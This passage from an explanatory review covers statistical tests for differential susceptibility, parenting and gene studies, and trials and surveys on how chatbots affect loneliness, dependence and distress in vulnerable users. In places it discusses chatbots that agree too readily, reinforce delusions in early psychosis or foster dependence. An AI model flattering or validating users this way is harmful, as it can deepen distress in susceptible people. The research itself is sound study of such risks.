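Researchers once judged the pattern by looking at the plotted lines. In 2012 Glenn Roisman and colleagues proposed stricter criteria, which became the usual standard. Their main test uses regions of significance, the ranges of E in which the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. A pattern counts as differential susceptibility only if the groups differ significantly both at two standard deviations below the average environment and at two above it. They also introduced the proportion of interaction, the share of the area between the two lines that lies on the good side of the crossing point. It is 0 for textbook diathesis-stress, 1 for textbook vantage sensitivity and 0.5 for a symmetrical crossing, and they suggested that values from 0.4 to 0.6 fit differential susceptibility well. Finally, they proposed that at least 16% of people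 should live in environments on the good side of the crossing.

The other main approach estimates the crossing point directly. Widaman, Helm and colleagues (2012), in *Distinguishing Ordinal and Disordinal Interactions*, rewrote the regression so that the crossing point, C, is one of its parameters:

- Others: Y = A₀ + B₁(E − C)
- Susceptible people: Y = A₀ + B₂(E − C)

Here A₀ is the outcome that both groups share at the crossing, and B₁ and B₂ are their slopes. The predictions are the same as before, but C now has a confidence interval. The data support a crossing if the whole interval lies inside the range of environments, but they cannot rule out the alternative if part of it lies outside.

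Widaman and colleagues tried this on 438 American children from a large study of early child care. They used the quality of care between 6 and 54 months as the environment and the teacher's rating of social skills in first grade as the outcome. The 95 children in the susceptible group carried a particular version of DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor. The two groups' lines crossed at a care quality of 2.74 (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 2.92), close to the average of 2.83 and well inside the observed range of 2.10 to 3.38. Care one standard deviation better was associated with social skills scores about 5 points higher among carriers and less than 1 point higher among the others, on a scale with a standard deviation of 13.

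The result looks like a clear case of differential susceptibility, but the sample was probably too small to be sure. Simulations in *Confidence intervals for distinguishing ordinal and disordinal interactions in multiple regression* (Lee, Lei and Brody, 2015) suggest that locating the point where the regression lines cross takes more than 500 people.

Both approaches also assume that the lines are straight. In the diathesis-stress pattern from the earlier table, susceptible users lose 6 points from poor chatbot behavior and gain 2 from good behavior, while other users lose 2 and gain 2. If poor, neutral and good behavior are coded as −1, 0 and 1, with equal numbers of people in each condition, the best straight line for susceptible users has a slope of 4 and a value of −1.33 at neutral. The line for other users has a slope of 2 and a value of 0 at neutral. The lines cross at 0.67, inside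 the coded range, and put susceptible users two-thirds of a point ahead of other users under good behavior, although both groups actually gain 2 points.

A researcher who checked only whether the lines crossed inside the range would report the wrong pattern here. Widaman and colleagues looked for curvature in each group before fitting straight lines, and found none. *Interacting With Curves* reports that if researchers skip this check and the real effects are curved, the false-positive rate for an interaction can reach 100% in realistic situations.

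### How the tests fail

Del Giudice (2017), in *Statistical Tests of Differential Susceptibility*, measured how often Roisman's criteria give the right answer. He simulated six million samples whose true pattern he had set, and ran the tests on each one.

The criteria miss real crossings unless the study is very large. When the interaction explains 1% of the variation in outcomes, which is realistic for this field, a study needs about 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It needs about 900 to show a significant difference at both ends, and about 3,100 if the proportion of interaction must also fall between 0.4 and 0.6. No study had included that many people at the time, and most published studies had between 200 and 700.

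The 0.4 to 0.6 window can also miss real cases. If the true value is 0.4, random error puts half of all estimates below the window, so a study of any size will detect the pattern at most half the time. Del Giudice argues from evolutionary models that exactly symmetrical crossings are unlikely, and a preliminary survey of published results put the typical value nearer 0.4 than 0.5.

Errors tend to favor diathesis-stress or vantage sensitivity, because either can be supported by a significant difference at one end of the range, while differential susceptibility requires one at both ends. When the true interaction is a symmetrical crossover, a small study can therefore find a difference only at the bad end and report diathesis-stress. A larger sample can also shift the result toward differential susceptibility. When the true proportion of interaction is 0.1, which is close to diathesis-stress,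 smaller studies usually indicate diathesis-stress, but beyond about 1,400 people the regions-of-significance test is more likely to indicate differential susceptibility.

Del Giudice recommends widening the window to between 0.2 and 0.8 and recruiting 50% more people than an ordinary calculation for detecting an interaction suggests. He also warns that these thresholds are arbitrary and stand in for a theory that would predict where the lines should cross. A study that covers only high-risk families can make differential susceptibility look like diathesis-stress, because it leaves out the good half of the range of environments. Even a perfectly measured diathesis-stress shape doesn't show that anything is wrong with the susceptible children, because the same shape can evolve when children adapt their development to the environment they expect.

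### Experiments with children

In most parenting studies, researchers don't assign the environment, so Belsky and colleagues require them to check that it is unrelated to the trait. If the two are related, irritable babies may be provoking harsh parenting, or harsh parenting may be making babies irritable. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the environment at random. Early experiments were encouraging. In one, a program for infants and toddlers reduced behavior problems most among those with highly negative temperaments. In another, training mothers to respond more sensitively improved attachment security most among highly reactive infants.

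The experiment closest to a chatbot tested Living Letters, a Dutch computer program that teaches kindergartners about letters and sounds. When a child makes a mistake, an animated teddy bear tutor repeats the instructions, then gives a hint, and finally demonstrates the answer. According to *Planned missing data in early literacy interventions* (Rippe and Merkelbach, 2021), the original study assigned 100 children to Living Letters or to a set of animated storybooks. Some of the children had mild perinatal adversity, meaning they were born slightly early or small for their gestational age. These children did worse than their classmates with the storybooks but better with Living Letters, by 1.24 standard deviations soon afterward and 1.11 a year later.

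A replication with 439 children found no such pattern for perinatal adversity as a whole, or for children who were only born small. The pattern appeared among the 49 children born slightly early, with effects of 0.38 and 0.37 standard deviations, about a third of the original size. This is modest support, because each condition had only about 25 of these children and the pattern appeared under only one of three definitions of susceptibility.

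Rippe and Merkelbach suggest some reasons for the smaller effects. In the first study, researchers made sure that the sessions took place twice a week and gave the final tests themselves. In the replication, teachers did both jobs, and the test had 23 items instead of 40. Trained assistants also gave better tests to a random subset of the children, to check whether poor measurement was the problem. Only the most precise of five ways of using these extra scores reproduced the earlier result. This analysis used the same children, so it can't count as another replication.

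The Living Letters experiment also tests only half of the theory. It can show that susceptible children gain more from a good program, but not that they would lose more from a harmful one, because animated storybooks are not a bad environment and the susceptible children who received them might have been behind their classmates anyway. Researchers usually can't ethically assign children to a harmful program, so experiments tend to provide evidence of benefits, while evidence of harm comes from observational studies.

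Averages can hide benefits too. *Video-feedback promotes sensitive limit-setting in parents of twin preschoolers*, a trial of a parenting program, notes that comparing whole groups could miss a stronger effect among the most susceptible parents. A developer who dropped a feature because its average benefit was small could likewise miss a larger benefit to susceptible users.

Findings on differential susceptibility are mixed overall. Del Giudice notes that meta-analyses have found reliable evidence of it in some domains, while individual studies disagree. The large cross-cohort comparisons mentioned earlier found that interactions between infant traits and parenting rarely replicate.

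### A crossing that few adults reach

Evidence from adults is especially useful for understanding chatbot users. In *Association of Childhood Adversity With Differential Susceptibility of Transdiagnostic Psychopathology*, Albott, Forbes and Anker (2018) used a national survey of 34,458 American adults, who were interviewed twice, about three years apart. They asked whether changes in stress, such as job loss, divorce or money trouble, were associated with larger changes in mental health among people who had experienced abuse, neglect or other adversity in childhood.

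Each additional unit of stress was associated with a 0.27 rise in symptoms of depression and general anxiety among people with high childhood adversity, and a 0.15 rise among people with none. The lines for the two groups cross within the observed range of stress, so Albott and colleagues conclude that childhood adversity may make people more sensitive to improvements as well as to stress.

That conclusion looks too strong given where the lines cross. When stress stayed the same, the high-adversity group had 0.21 more symptoms, and the gap shrank by 0.12 for each unit that stress fell. The lines therefore cross when stress has fallen by 0.21/0.12, or 1.75 units. Few people's stress falls that much in three years. Across all the disorders in the study, only 0.1% to 1.2% of people were beyond the crossing, far below Roisman's 16%. For nearly everyone, the pattern looks like diathesis-stress.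 The difference in slopes still matters because people with high adversity had more to gain from any fall in stress, even if they rarely ended up with fewer symptoms than the others.

The effects in the survey were modest. The models explained only 0.3% to 0.5% of the variation in mental health, and because a quarter of the sample had high adversity, a large effect would have shown up in that figure. With a smaller susceptible group, explained variation can be small even when a few people suffer a great deal, because it is an average over people. For example, the chatbot update cut good outcomes from 90% to 50% among a susceptible 2% of users and raised them by 2 points among everyone else, but the difference between the groups would explain only about 1% of the variation in outcomes.

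The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who become depressed or start drinking heavily are more likely to lose jobs and partners, so worse mental health may have caused some of the stress.

### The trouble with candidate genes

For about two decades, many researchers hoped that genes would identify susceptible people. In a candidate-gene study, they choose one gene for its presumed role in the brain and test whether people with different versions of it respond differently to their surroundings. A famous 2003 study examined a gene that affects how brain cells take up serotonin. Researchers hypothesized that people with the short version would be more likely to become depressed after stressful events.

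In 2009 Belsky and Michael Pluess reread this literature and noticed that carriers of the supposed risk versions often did better than other people when life went well. They proposed calling these versions plasticity genes. Zhang and Belsky cite a 2006 study that supports this reading. Its researchers measured positive life events as well as negative ones, and found that carriers of the short version of the serotonin transporter gene did worse than others after negative events and better after positive ones.

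But the studies were often tiny. One early study of the dopamine gene DRD4 used 47 twins. Common gene variants rarely explain even 1% of the variation in a trait, as Del Giudice notes, and their interactions with the environment are even harder to detect. Researchers could also choose among many genes, environments and outcomes, often without correcting for how many combinations they tried. All of this makes the findings less likely to replicate.

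Some of the most telling evidence came from supporters of the theory. Belsky, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Differential susceptibility to effects of maternal sensitivity?*, tested a set of candidate plasticity genes and found almost no sign that they changed how much a mother's sensitivity affected her child. The children came from the same child-care study in which Widaman and colleagues had found a textbook crossing for DRD4. The two analyses examined different environments, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they make it risky to treat DRD4 as a general marker of susceptibility.

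The laboratory in that study also had trouble identifying gene variants. When it analyzed some samples twice, the results agreed 83% of the time for DRD4 and 80% for the serotonin gene. Researchers still publish papers on single variants. *Interaction between Risk Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms of Developmental Dyslexia and Parental Education*, from 2024, uses the method of Widaman and colleagues to argue that one variant makes children's reading more responsive to their parents' education.

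A newer method searches many genetic variants instead of starting with one chosen gene. Identical twins share their genes, so differences between them must come from their separate experiences or from measurement error. If pairs with a certain variant differ more than other pairs, the variant may make people more responsive to experience. Researchers can then combine thousands of these small associations into a score. *Practitioner Review* (Assary, Krebs and Eley, 2023) describes a study in which parenting clearly affected the emotional problems of children with high scores, for better or worse, but had little effect on those of children with low scores.

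Chatbot developers could easily repeat the mistakes of candidate-gene research, even without genetic data. Chat logs contain hundreds of possible markers, such as message length and the time of night a user writes, and a developer could test each one against dozens of outcomes.

### One kind of susceptibility or many?

Writers often describe susceptibility as a general trait. A popular metaphor divides children into orchids, which need careful tending, and dandelions, which grow anywhere. If susceptibility is general, a developer could give each user a single vulnerability score and apply it to every chatbot behavior. But if people are susceptible to different things, a single score would have the same problem as average safety scores, because it would blend a person's strong sensitivity to one behavior with ordinary sensitivity to others.

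Belsky, Zhang and Sayler (2021), in *Differential susceptibility 2.0*, analyzed data on 1,364 children from the same American child-care study. Earlier work had found that better care went with stronger early academic skills, and that more hours in care went with more behavior problems. They tested whether the same children accounted for both effects.

Belsky and colleagues removed one child at a time from the data and recalculated the effects of the quality and hours of care. If an effect shrank without a particular child, they treated that child as susceptible to it. Susceptibility to the quality of care was unrelated to susceptibility to the hours of care, with a correlation of −0.01. The top third for both effects included 147 children, close to the 152 expected by chance.

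This would be strong evidence against a single score if the method measured susceptibility well, but it may not. A child's score reflects their influence on the result, which depends on how unusual their care was and how far their outcome was from the prediction. A child in excellent care who is clever for other reasons gets a high score, while a very susceptible child in average care scores near zero. Nobody can observe what a different nursery would have done for a particular child, and the method doesn't solve that problem. Both scores are so noisy that they could be uncorrelated even if a general trait existed.

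Belsky and colleagues checked whether their method could find overlap. The children whose academic skills depended most on the quality of care were also those whose language depended most on it. But both comparisons used the same environment, and a child who does unexpectedly well on one kind of test tends to do well on the other, so the scores would overlap even if all the children were equally susceptible.

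Another result offers some evidence that susceptibility is a general trait. Among 449 White children with genetic data, those who were highly susceptible to both effects tended to carry more of three supposed plasticity genes. The association explained only 2.5% of the variation and relied on genes with a poor record in earlier research. Belsky and colleagues warn against extending their findings beyond these two effects of child care. *Environmental harshness and unpredictability* examines the same question for other kinds of hardship.

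Researchers don't agree on how to measure a general trait of sensitivity. Some look for a biological or temperamental marker that changes the effect of the environment, some use questionnaires about being a highly sensitive person, and others use the genetic scores from twins. Assary and colleagues know of no study that has compared these approaches, so each could measure something different. They also worry about the many websites that offer to calculate people's sensitivity from a questionnaire or a DNA sample.

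The case for a single vulnerability score is therefore unproven, and the chatbot examples are a reason to prefer separate measures. Reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder and agreeing with someone in early psychosis would do harm through different mechanisms, and nothing suggests that a person susceptible to one must be susceptible to the other. If both people were scored as highly vulnerable, the chatbot could not work out from the score what to avoid with either.

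### From parenting to chatbots

Researchers can easily use the same regression to study chatbots, and the same warnings apply. A study should include both good and bad chatbot behavior, check for nonlinear effects, and compare how steeply each group's outcomes change with that behavior.

The environmental scale is harder to apply to chatbots, because people agree less about what makes a good chatbot reply than about what makes good child care. Researchers who combined warmth, bluntness, length and agreeableness into one measure of quality would be assuming that the same behavior is good for everyone. Each behavior needs its own scale, and the analysis has to allow the two groups' slopes to have opposite signs.

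Chatbots also respond to their users, much as parents respond to difficult babies. A person who asks for reassurance gets more of it, so the trait and the environment become correlated, a problem Belsky and colleagues warn about. Developers can address this problem by randomly assigning different versions of a chatbot to very large numbers of people, which parenting researchers mostly can't do. They can also compare versions that differ sharply. Del Giudice explains that interactions look small in observational studies partly because most families are near the middle of the range, and that experiments can show larger ones. However, his and Roisman's measures of an interaction's shape don't apply to such experiments, because those measures depend on how environments are distributed in ordinary life.

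The effect sizes don't transfer to chatbots. Child-care studies add up years of experience beginning in infancy, while a chatbot may enter an adult's life for only a few weeks. Belsky's evolutionary argument concerns how childhood forecasts the adult world, so it gives little reason to expect that the adults most easily harmed by a chatbot will also gain most from a good one. Psychologists also don't know how long susceptibility lasts. Assary and colleagues found no studies that followed people's sensitivity over their lives. A developer who measured it once, when a user signed up, would be assuming that it stays stable, which nobody has yet shown even in children.

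## Randomized trials of chatbots with human participants

Unlike most parenting researchers, chatbot researchers can randomly assign people to different conditions. Several trials have followed people for three to five weeks, and a few also tested whether lonely or otherwise vulnerable participants responded differently.

### Nine versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a modality (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Each condition had about 109 people. The four outcomes were loneliness,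 social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. A few small differences between topics were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With nine conditions and four outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance, so the revised result is more trustworthy. Anyone who cites this trial as evidence that voice protects people from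 loneliness is relying on the older analysis.

The finding that survived is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever condition they were assigned to. The coefficients in the first version were small, ranging from −0.06 to 0.03 according to Guingrich and Graziano, who ran a companion-chatbot trial described below. Fang and colleagues did not randomize time spent. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. The study of Chinese adolescents mentioned earlier makes the second explanation plausible, because it found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI but not the reverse.

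The finding that voice's advantage faded among heavy users has the same weakness. People became heavy or light users after the trial began, and the assigned condition may have influenced which they became. Heavy users of voice and heavy users of text could therefore be different kinds of people, even though the full groups were alike at the start.

Loneliness and socializing fell slightly over the month across all conditions, with a coefficient of −0.02. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to these declines.

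Fang and colleagues also looked at personal traits. In the first version of the paper, people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. In the revised version, trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it were associated with both dependence and problematic use. These associations alone don't show that people with these traits are more susceptible to the chatbot's behavior, because they could do worse than others whatever the chatbot does.

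A person who begins the month lonely will probably end it fairly lonely whether the chatbot uses text or voice. To show that loneliness makes people susceptible, researchers would have to find that the assigned modality or topic affected lonely participants more than others. Trust and attraction are even harder to interpret, because people may develop them by using the chatbot a lot.

Even a perfect analysis of this trial would have had few susceptible participants to study. If 2% of participants were highly susceptible, there were about 20 of them, or roughly two per condition, and at least one of the nine conditions would probably have had none by chance. Combining the three topics gives six or seven susceptible people per modality, which is enough to detect a difference between two modalities only if it exceeded one and a half standard deviations. If all 20 had become lonelier by one standard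 deviation, average loneliness across the trial would have risen by only 0.02 standard deviations.

A trial of this size may include no one with a rarer condition. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. At that rate, a random sample of 981 users has about an even chance of including nobody with such signs in a given week. The trial is decent evidence that voice and topic make little difference to most people over a month, but it provides almost no evidence about a small susceptible group.

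### A companion chatbot against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a control group that didn't use a chatbot, which the larger trial lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

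The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that includes friendships and belonging) or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. After a week, however, the chatbot group reported more desire to connect, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The difference was similar after two weeks and no longer significant after three. It isn't clear whether this was good or bad for the chatbot users, because someone who agrees with "I want or need company right now" might be feeling sociable or alone.

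Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result hides a pattern among participants. Participants who wanted more connection on day 1 were more likely to anthropomorphize Replika, or attribute humanlike qualities to it such as feelings and consciousness. Those who anthropomorphized it more also reported a larger impact on their social lives. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association runs through an intermediate variable, the coefficient was 0.54 from wanting connection to anthropomorphism and 0.30 from anthropomorphism to reported impact. Their product, 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33), is a little over half of the total association between wanting connection and reported impact.

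This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because the trial randomized who got Replika but not how much participants wanted company or saw a mind in a chatbot. Someone who feels that Replika has helped may start to see it as more human, which would reverse the second step. Alternatively, some people may give high ratings to everything.

Results from the word-game group are a reason to take that last possibility seriously. Players who attributed humanlike qualities to the games also reported a larger social impact, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Yet seeing humanlike qualities in Wordle seems unlikely to change anyone's friendships. The groups did differ in the first step of the mediation, since wanting connection did not predict anthropomorphizing the games. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the mediation is specific to the chatbot,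 but they base this on a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other. As with subgroups in a medical trial, that conclusion requires a direct test of the difference between the groups.

The outcome measure is also a problem because it asked participants to rate how helpful or harmful the daily task had been for their social interactions and relationships. That requires them to judge the task's effect on themselves, which nobody can observe. The main analysis then ignored the direction of the ratings, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" counted the same. When Guingrich and Graziano restored the direction, people who anthropomorphized Replika more reported more positive effects, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.71. Anthropomorphism showed no such relationship with scores on the separate social health scale. The path therefore mostly reflects people who believed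 that the chatbot had helped them, and it is poor evidence that the average concealed a group whom Replika harmed.

Researchers could test the idea better by randomly assigning people to more or less humanlike versions of one chatbot. The MIT trial came fairly close to this with its engaging and neutral voices, and the choice of voice had no significant effect.

Guingrich and Graziano also used five measures from day 1 (mental health conditions, loneliness, neuroticism, self-esteem and social health) to sort the 78 chatbot users who finished the study into 31 vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The vulnerable group did not report a larger social impact than the less vulnerable group (p = 0.40).

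This is evidence against the idea that vulnerable people in general react much more strongly to a companion chatbot. However, with groups of this size, the difference would have had to be about 0.65 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The vulnerable group also included 31 of the 78 participants, or 40% of the sample. If the people at risk are the most extreme 2%, only one or two of them were in the study, and averaging across the 31 would have hidden any unusual response. A more direct test would measure whether being assigned to Replika instead of word games changed loneliness more for vulnerable participants than for others.

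A follow-up survey four weeks later found that the chatbot was less habit-forming than the games. Of the chatbot users who responded, 22% had carried on with Replika after the study, compared with 62% of the players. But six of the 65 chatbot users were still using it a month later. If a companion chatbot creates harmful habits in a few people, they would be among those six, who are too few to analyze.

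In a five-week trial reported in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters every day, while another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Gender identity and earlier experience with AI influenced how attached people felt and how empathic they found the chatbot. These are differences in how people perceived the chatbot, and a person can be attached to a chatbot without coming to harm.

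### A breakup chatbot that helped

The best evidence against worrying about susceptible users comes from people who were already distressed. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, recruited 254 adults who had been through a breakup. About half were assigned to a single conversation, usually about 20 minutes long, with a chatbot called overit, and the others only filled in surveys. The chatbot asked about the breakup, looked for a limiting belief such as "I'm not good enough", questioned the evidence for it and helped the person consider other explanations.

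A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among the chatbot users who responded and by 3.7 points among the controls, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about five weeks, the advantage had shrunk to roughly 3 points, mainly because the controls kept improving. Part of the early benefit may have come from a personal "breakup recovery score" that only the chatbot group saw, rather than from the conversation.

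The effect did not vary significantly with any of the moderators that Menzel and colleagues had preregistered, which were anxious or avoidant attachment, the length of the relationship, the time since it ended, being in a new relationship and staying in contact with the former partner. Distress at the start did not significantly change the effect either.

The average effect was 5.36 points with a standard error of 1.19, which is very clear for a trial of this size, but the trial could easily have missed differences between groups of users. If the effect had differed by half that amount between two equal groups, the trial would have had only about a 20% chance of finding a significant interaction. For starting distress, the estimated interaction was 0.17 points for each point of distress, with a standard error of 0.10. The chatbot's effect could therefore plausibly differ by as much as 4 points,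 which is most of the average benefit, between two people one standard deviation (about 11 points) apart in starting distress.

Menzel and colleagues did find two differences in tests they added afterwards. The chatbot seemed to help younger people more, and men more than women. Distress fell by 14.7 points among men who used the chatbot and 3.3 among men who did not, compared with 7.4 and 3.8 among women. Distress fell more with the chatbot in both sexes, so the effect did not reverse. Only 21 men in the chatbot group completed the follow-up, and Menzel and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for later studies.

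The trial also contains a sign of unequal effects that doesn't depend on choosing the right moderator. If the chatbot had helped everyone by the same amount, changes in distress would have varied equally in both groups. Instead, their standard deviation was 9.34 points with the chatbot and 6.58 without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Unless the chatbot users answered less consistently, the effect must have varied between people, with a standard deviation of at least 2.76 points (9.34 − 6.58). If individual effects followed a bell curve with that minimum standard deviation, about 2% of people would have ended the week more distressed than they would have been without the chatbot. Under other distributions, the share could be zero or considerably higher.

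The formula for the fraction harmed gives limits without assuming the shape of any distribution. Distress fell at least slightly for 84.8% of chatbot users and 68.5% of controls. If any fall counts as improvement, between 0 and 15.2% of people would have improved without the chatbot but not with it. The trial therefore shows a real average benefit but doesn't establish whether the chatbot left a few people worse off than they would have been without it.

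Menzel and colleagues designed Overit to challenge users' beliefs because they think ordinary models tend to agree too readily, and they used a separate call to the model to check whether it had done so. Some participants found its directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. Good results from Overit are therefore weak evidence about chatbots that mostly validate their users.

### The people whom trials leave out

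If about 2% of people are highly susceptible, each of these trials probably had about two of them in any one chatbot group.

| Trial | What chance decided | Pattern it could have detected | Highly susceptible people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Modality and topic | Stronger responses to voice or topic, but none of the three patterns, because no version was clearly good or bad | 20 of 981, about 2 per condition |
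| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Vantage sensitivity if Replika helped, greater vulnerability if it harmed | 4 of 183, about 2 with Replika |
| Chandra and colleagues | Daily emotional use or usual use | Vantage sensitivity if daily use helped, greater vulnerability if it harmed | 3 of 149, about 2 with daily use |
| Menzel and colleagues | One helpful session or none | Vantage sensitivity only | 5 of 254, about 2 with the chatbot |

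None of the four trials could have established differential susceptibility, which requires a good chatbot, a bad one and a neutral comparison in the same study.

The expected numbers are right only if susceptible people join trials as often as anyone else, and they probably don't. Guingrich and Graziano recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 95% from earlier studies. Participants who did the daily task on fewer than four days in a week risked losing their place. Menzel and colleagues also used Prolific, and their app ran only on iPhones. Their participants had gone through breakups almost 18 months earlier on average. A person in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to meet all these requirements, even though none of them mentions mental illness.

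Trials can also miss harm when participants drop out. In the breakup trial, 42 of the 121 people assigned to the chatbot did not respond to the follow-up a week later, many times the two or three highly susceptible people expected among the 121. The dropout rate was similar in the control group, but this is only mildly reassuring because people can leave the two groups for different reasons. The follow-up would not include anyone who deleted the app because a conversation upset them.

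Trials of therapy chatbots recruit people with symptoms, so they should include far more susceptible users. Menzel and colleagues cite Therabot, the first fully generative therapy chatbot tested in a randomized trial, which reduced depression symptoms by an average of 39% over four weeks. That average doesn't show whether some patients got worse. Researchers also commonly exclude people with psychosis, mania or active suicidal thoughts, which they do for good ethical reasons, but the exclusion improves the average. In the earlier example of the chatbot update, a trial that excluded the susceptible 2% would report a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 1.16, and no further analysis of its data could uncover the harm.

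Researchers could recruit only vulnerable people. Such a trial could include enough of them to estimate the average effect on that group. But without less vulnerable people for comparison, it couldn't show whether vulnerability makes people respond more strongly.

A trial's result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In a trial published in 2026 by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues, texting a human stranger was better for loneliness than talking to a highly supportive chatbot, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A chatbot that looks helpful compared with no intervention can therefore look disappointing compared with a person. A susceptible user who gives up human company for a chatbot could be worse off even if the chatbot itself does no harm.

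Researchers can't ethically assign people with early psychosis to a chatbot expected to reinforce delusions. They could, however, recruit people who already use an ordinary chatbot and randomly switch half of them to a version that should be safer, which wouldn't expose anyone to a risk they weren't already taking. If susceptible users improved more than others after the switch, this would be evidence that the ordinary version had been keeping them from improving. Reserving half of the places for susceptible users, as in the quota sampling described earlier, would keep the trial to a manageable size.

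## Surveys, chat logs and clinical records from chatbots in use

Randomized trials mostly miss people in crisis. Surveys of regular users, hospital records and donated chat logs include far more of them, but nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, so it is much harder to tell how the chatbot affected them.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Character.AI is a service where people chat with invented characters, such as romantic partners, mentors and figures from fiction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8%, but 51% described the chatbot they used most with words like "friend" or "companion".

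People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them for other reasons (coefficient −0.48, adjusted for intensity of use). The coefficient was −0.32 when companionship was measured from the written descriptions and −0.27 when it was measured from the chat histories. In the survey data, more intense use in general was associated with higher well-being.

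Participants took the survey only once, so it can't show whether chatbot companion use or low well-being came first. Three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who is lonely or lacks support or belonging has a reason to look for a chatbot companion, and would have scored low before sending a first message.

The overall association between companionship use and well-being matters less for finding susceptible users than the factors that strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with especially low well-being among people who used them intensively or told them a lot about themselves. Both results were significant when they defined companionship use by a person's stated main reason for using chatbots, but neither was when they used the written descriptions instead.

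Stanford's publicity emphasized a different moderator, the number of friends and relatives a person can confide in. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use was correlated with poor well-being among people with small networks. The summary at the top of Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* makes the stronger claim that such people felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots.

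The paper's results don't support either claim. The association between companionship and well-being did not vary significantly with network size (an interaction of 0.07, p = 0.51). The interaction between intensity and network size was significant, but in the opposite direction. In that model, the slope of well-being on intensity is 0.25 − 0.11N, where N is network size in standard deviations from the average. The slope is 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone one above. Intense use was therefore associated with higher well-being at both network sizes, and more strongly among people with few confidants.

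The study doesn't show that network size is irrelevant to companionship either. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction between the two runs from −0.14 to 0.28. At the upper end, companionship would be associated with much lower well-being among people with small networks and almost no difference among people with large ones. At the lower end, the pattern would reverse. Zhang and colleagues' equivalence test put the interaction inside the range they considered negligible, −0.10 to 0.10. Since that range is narrower than the confidence interval, the test probably used a scale on which an effect confined to 12% of people counts as small.

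### Seven types of companion user

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model, which included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use, explained about half of the variation in loneliness. The amount of chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness, but it could still contribute indirectly. If heavy use leads to problematic use, which then leads to loneliness, the effect of heavy use might not show up in a model that already includes problematic use.

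Liu and colleagues used a cluster analysis, which groups people who gave similar answers, to identify seven types of user. Some types had gained social confidence, while others risked further isolation. They conclude that companion chatbots can help some users and harm others, which would be an effect reversal.

That may be true, but a survey of current users can't establish it, because the types describe how people are doing when they already use a chatbot. The confident users may have been confident before they started. Cluster analysis also sorts people into groups whether or not natural groups exist.

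### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared what people wrote before and after they started using Replika. They looked for Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", treated each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, and collected everything the person posted in the year before and the year after. They matched 1,984 of these users with three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in voice assistant forums, and people who did neither. They then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users.

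Software trained on mental health forums classified the posts. The share of Replika users' posts expressing loneliness rose 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more than in the other groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Their language also became more focused on other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a positive sign. In 18 interviews, users of companion chatbots described emotional support and practice at socializing, but also over-reliance and withdrawal.

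This is better evidence than a single survey because fixed differences between the groups cancel out. But the method can't remove the effect of events around the time a person started using Replika. One interviewee modeled a chatbot on a partner who had died. A bereavement like that could lead someone both to start using a companion chatbot and to write lonelier posts for a year.

The language might also change because the topic changed. People who join a Replika forum often explain why they wanted a companion, and those posts count toward the total.

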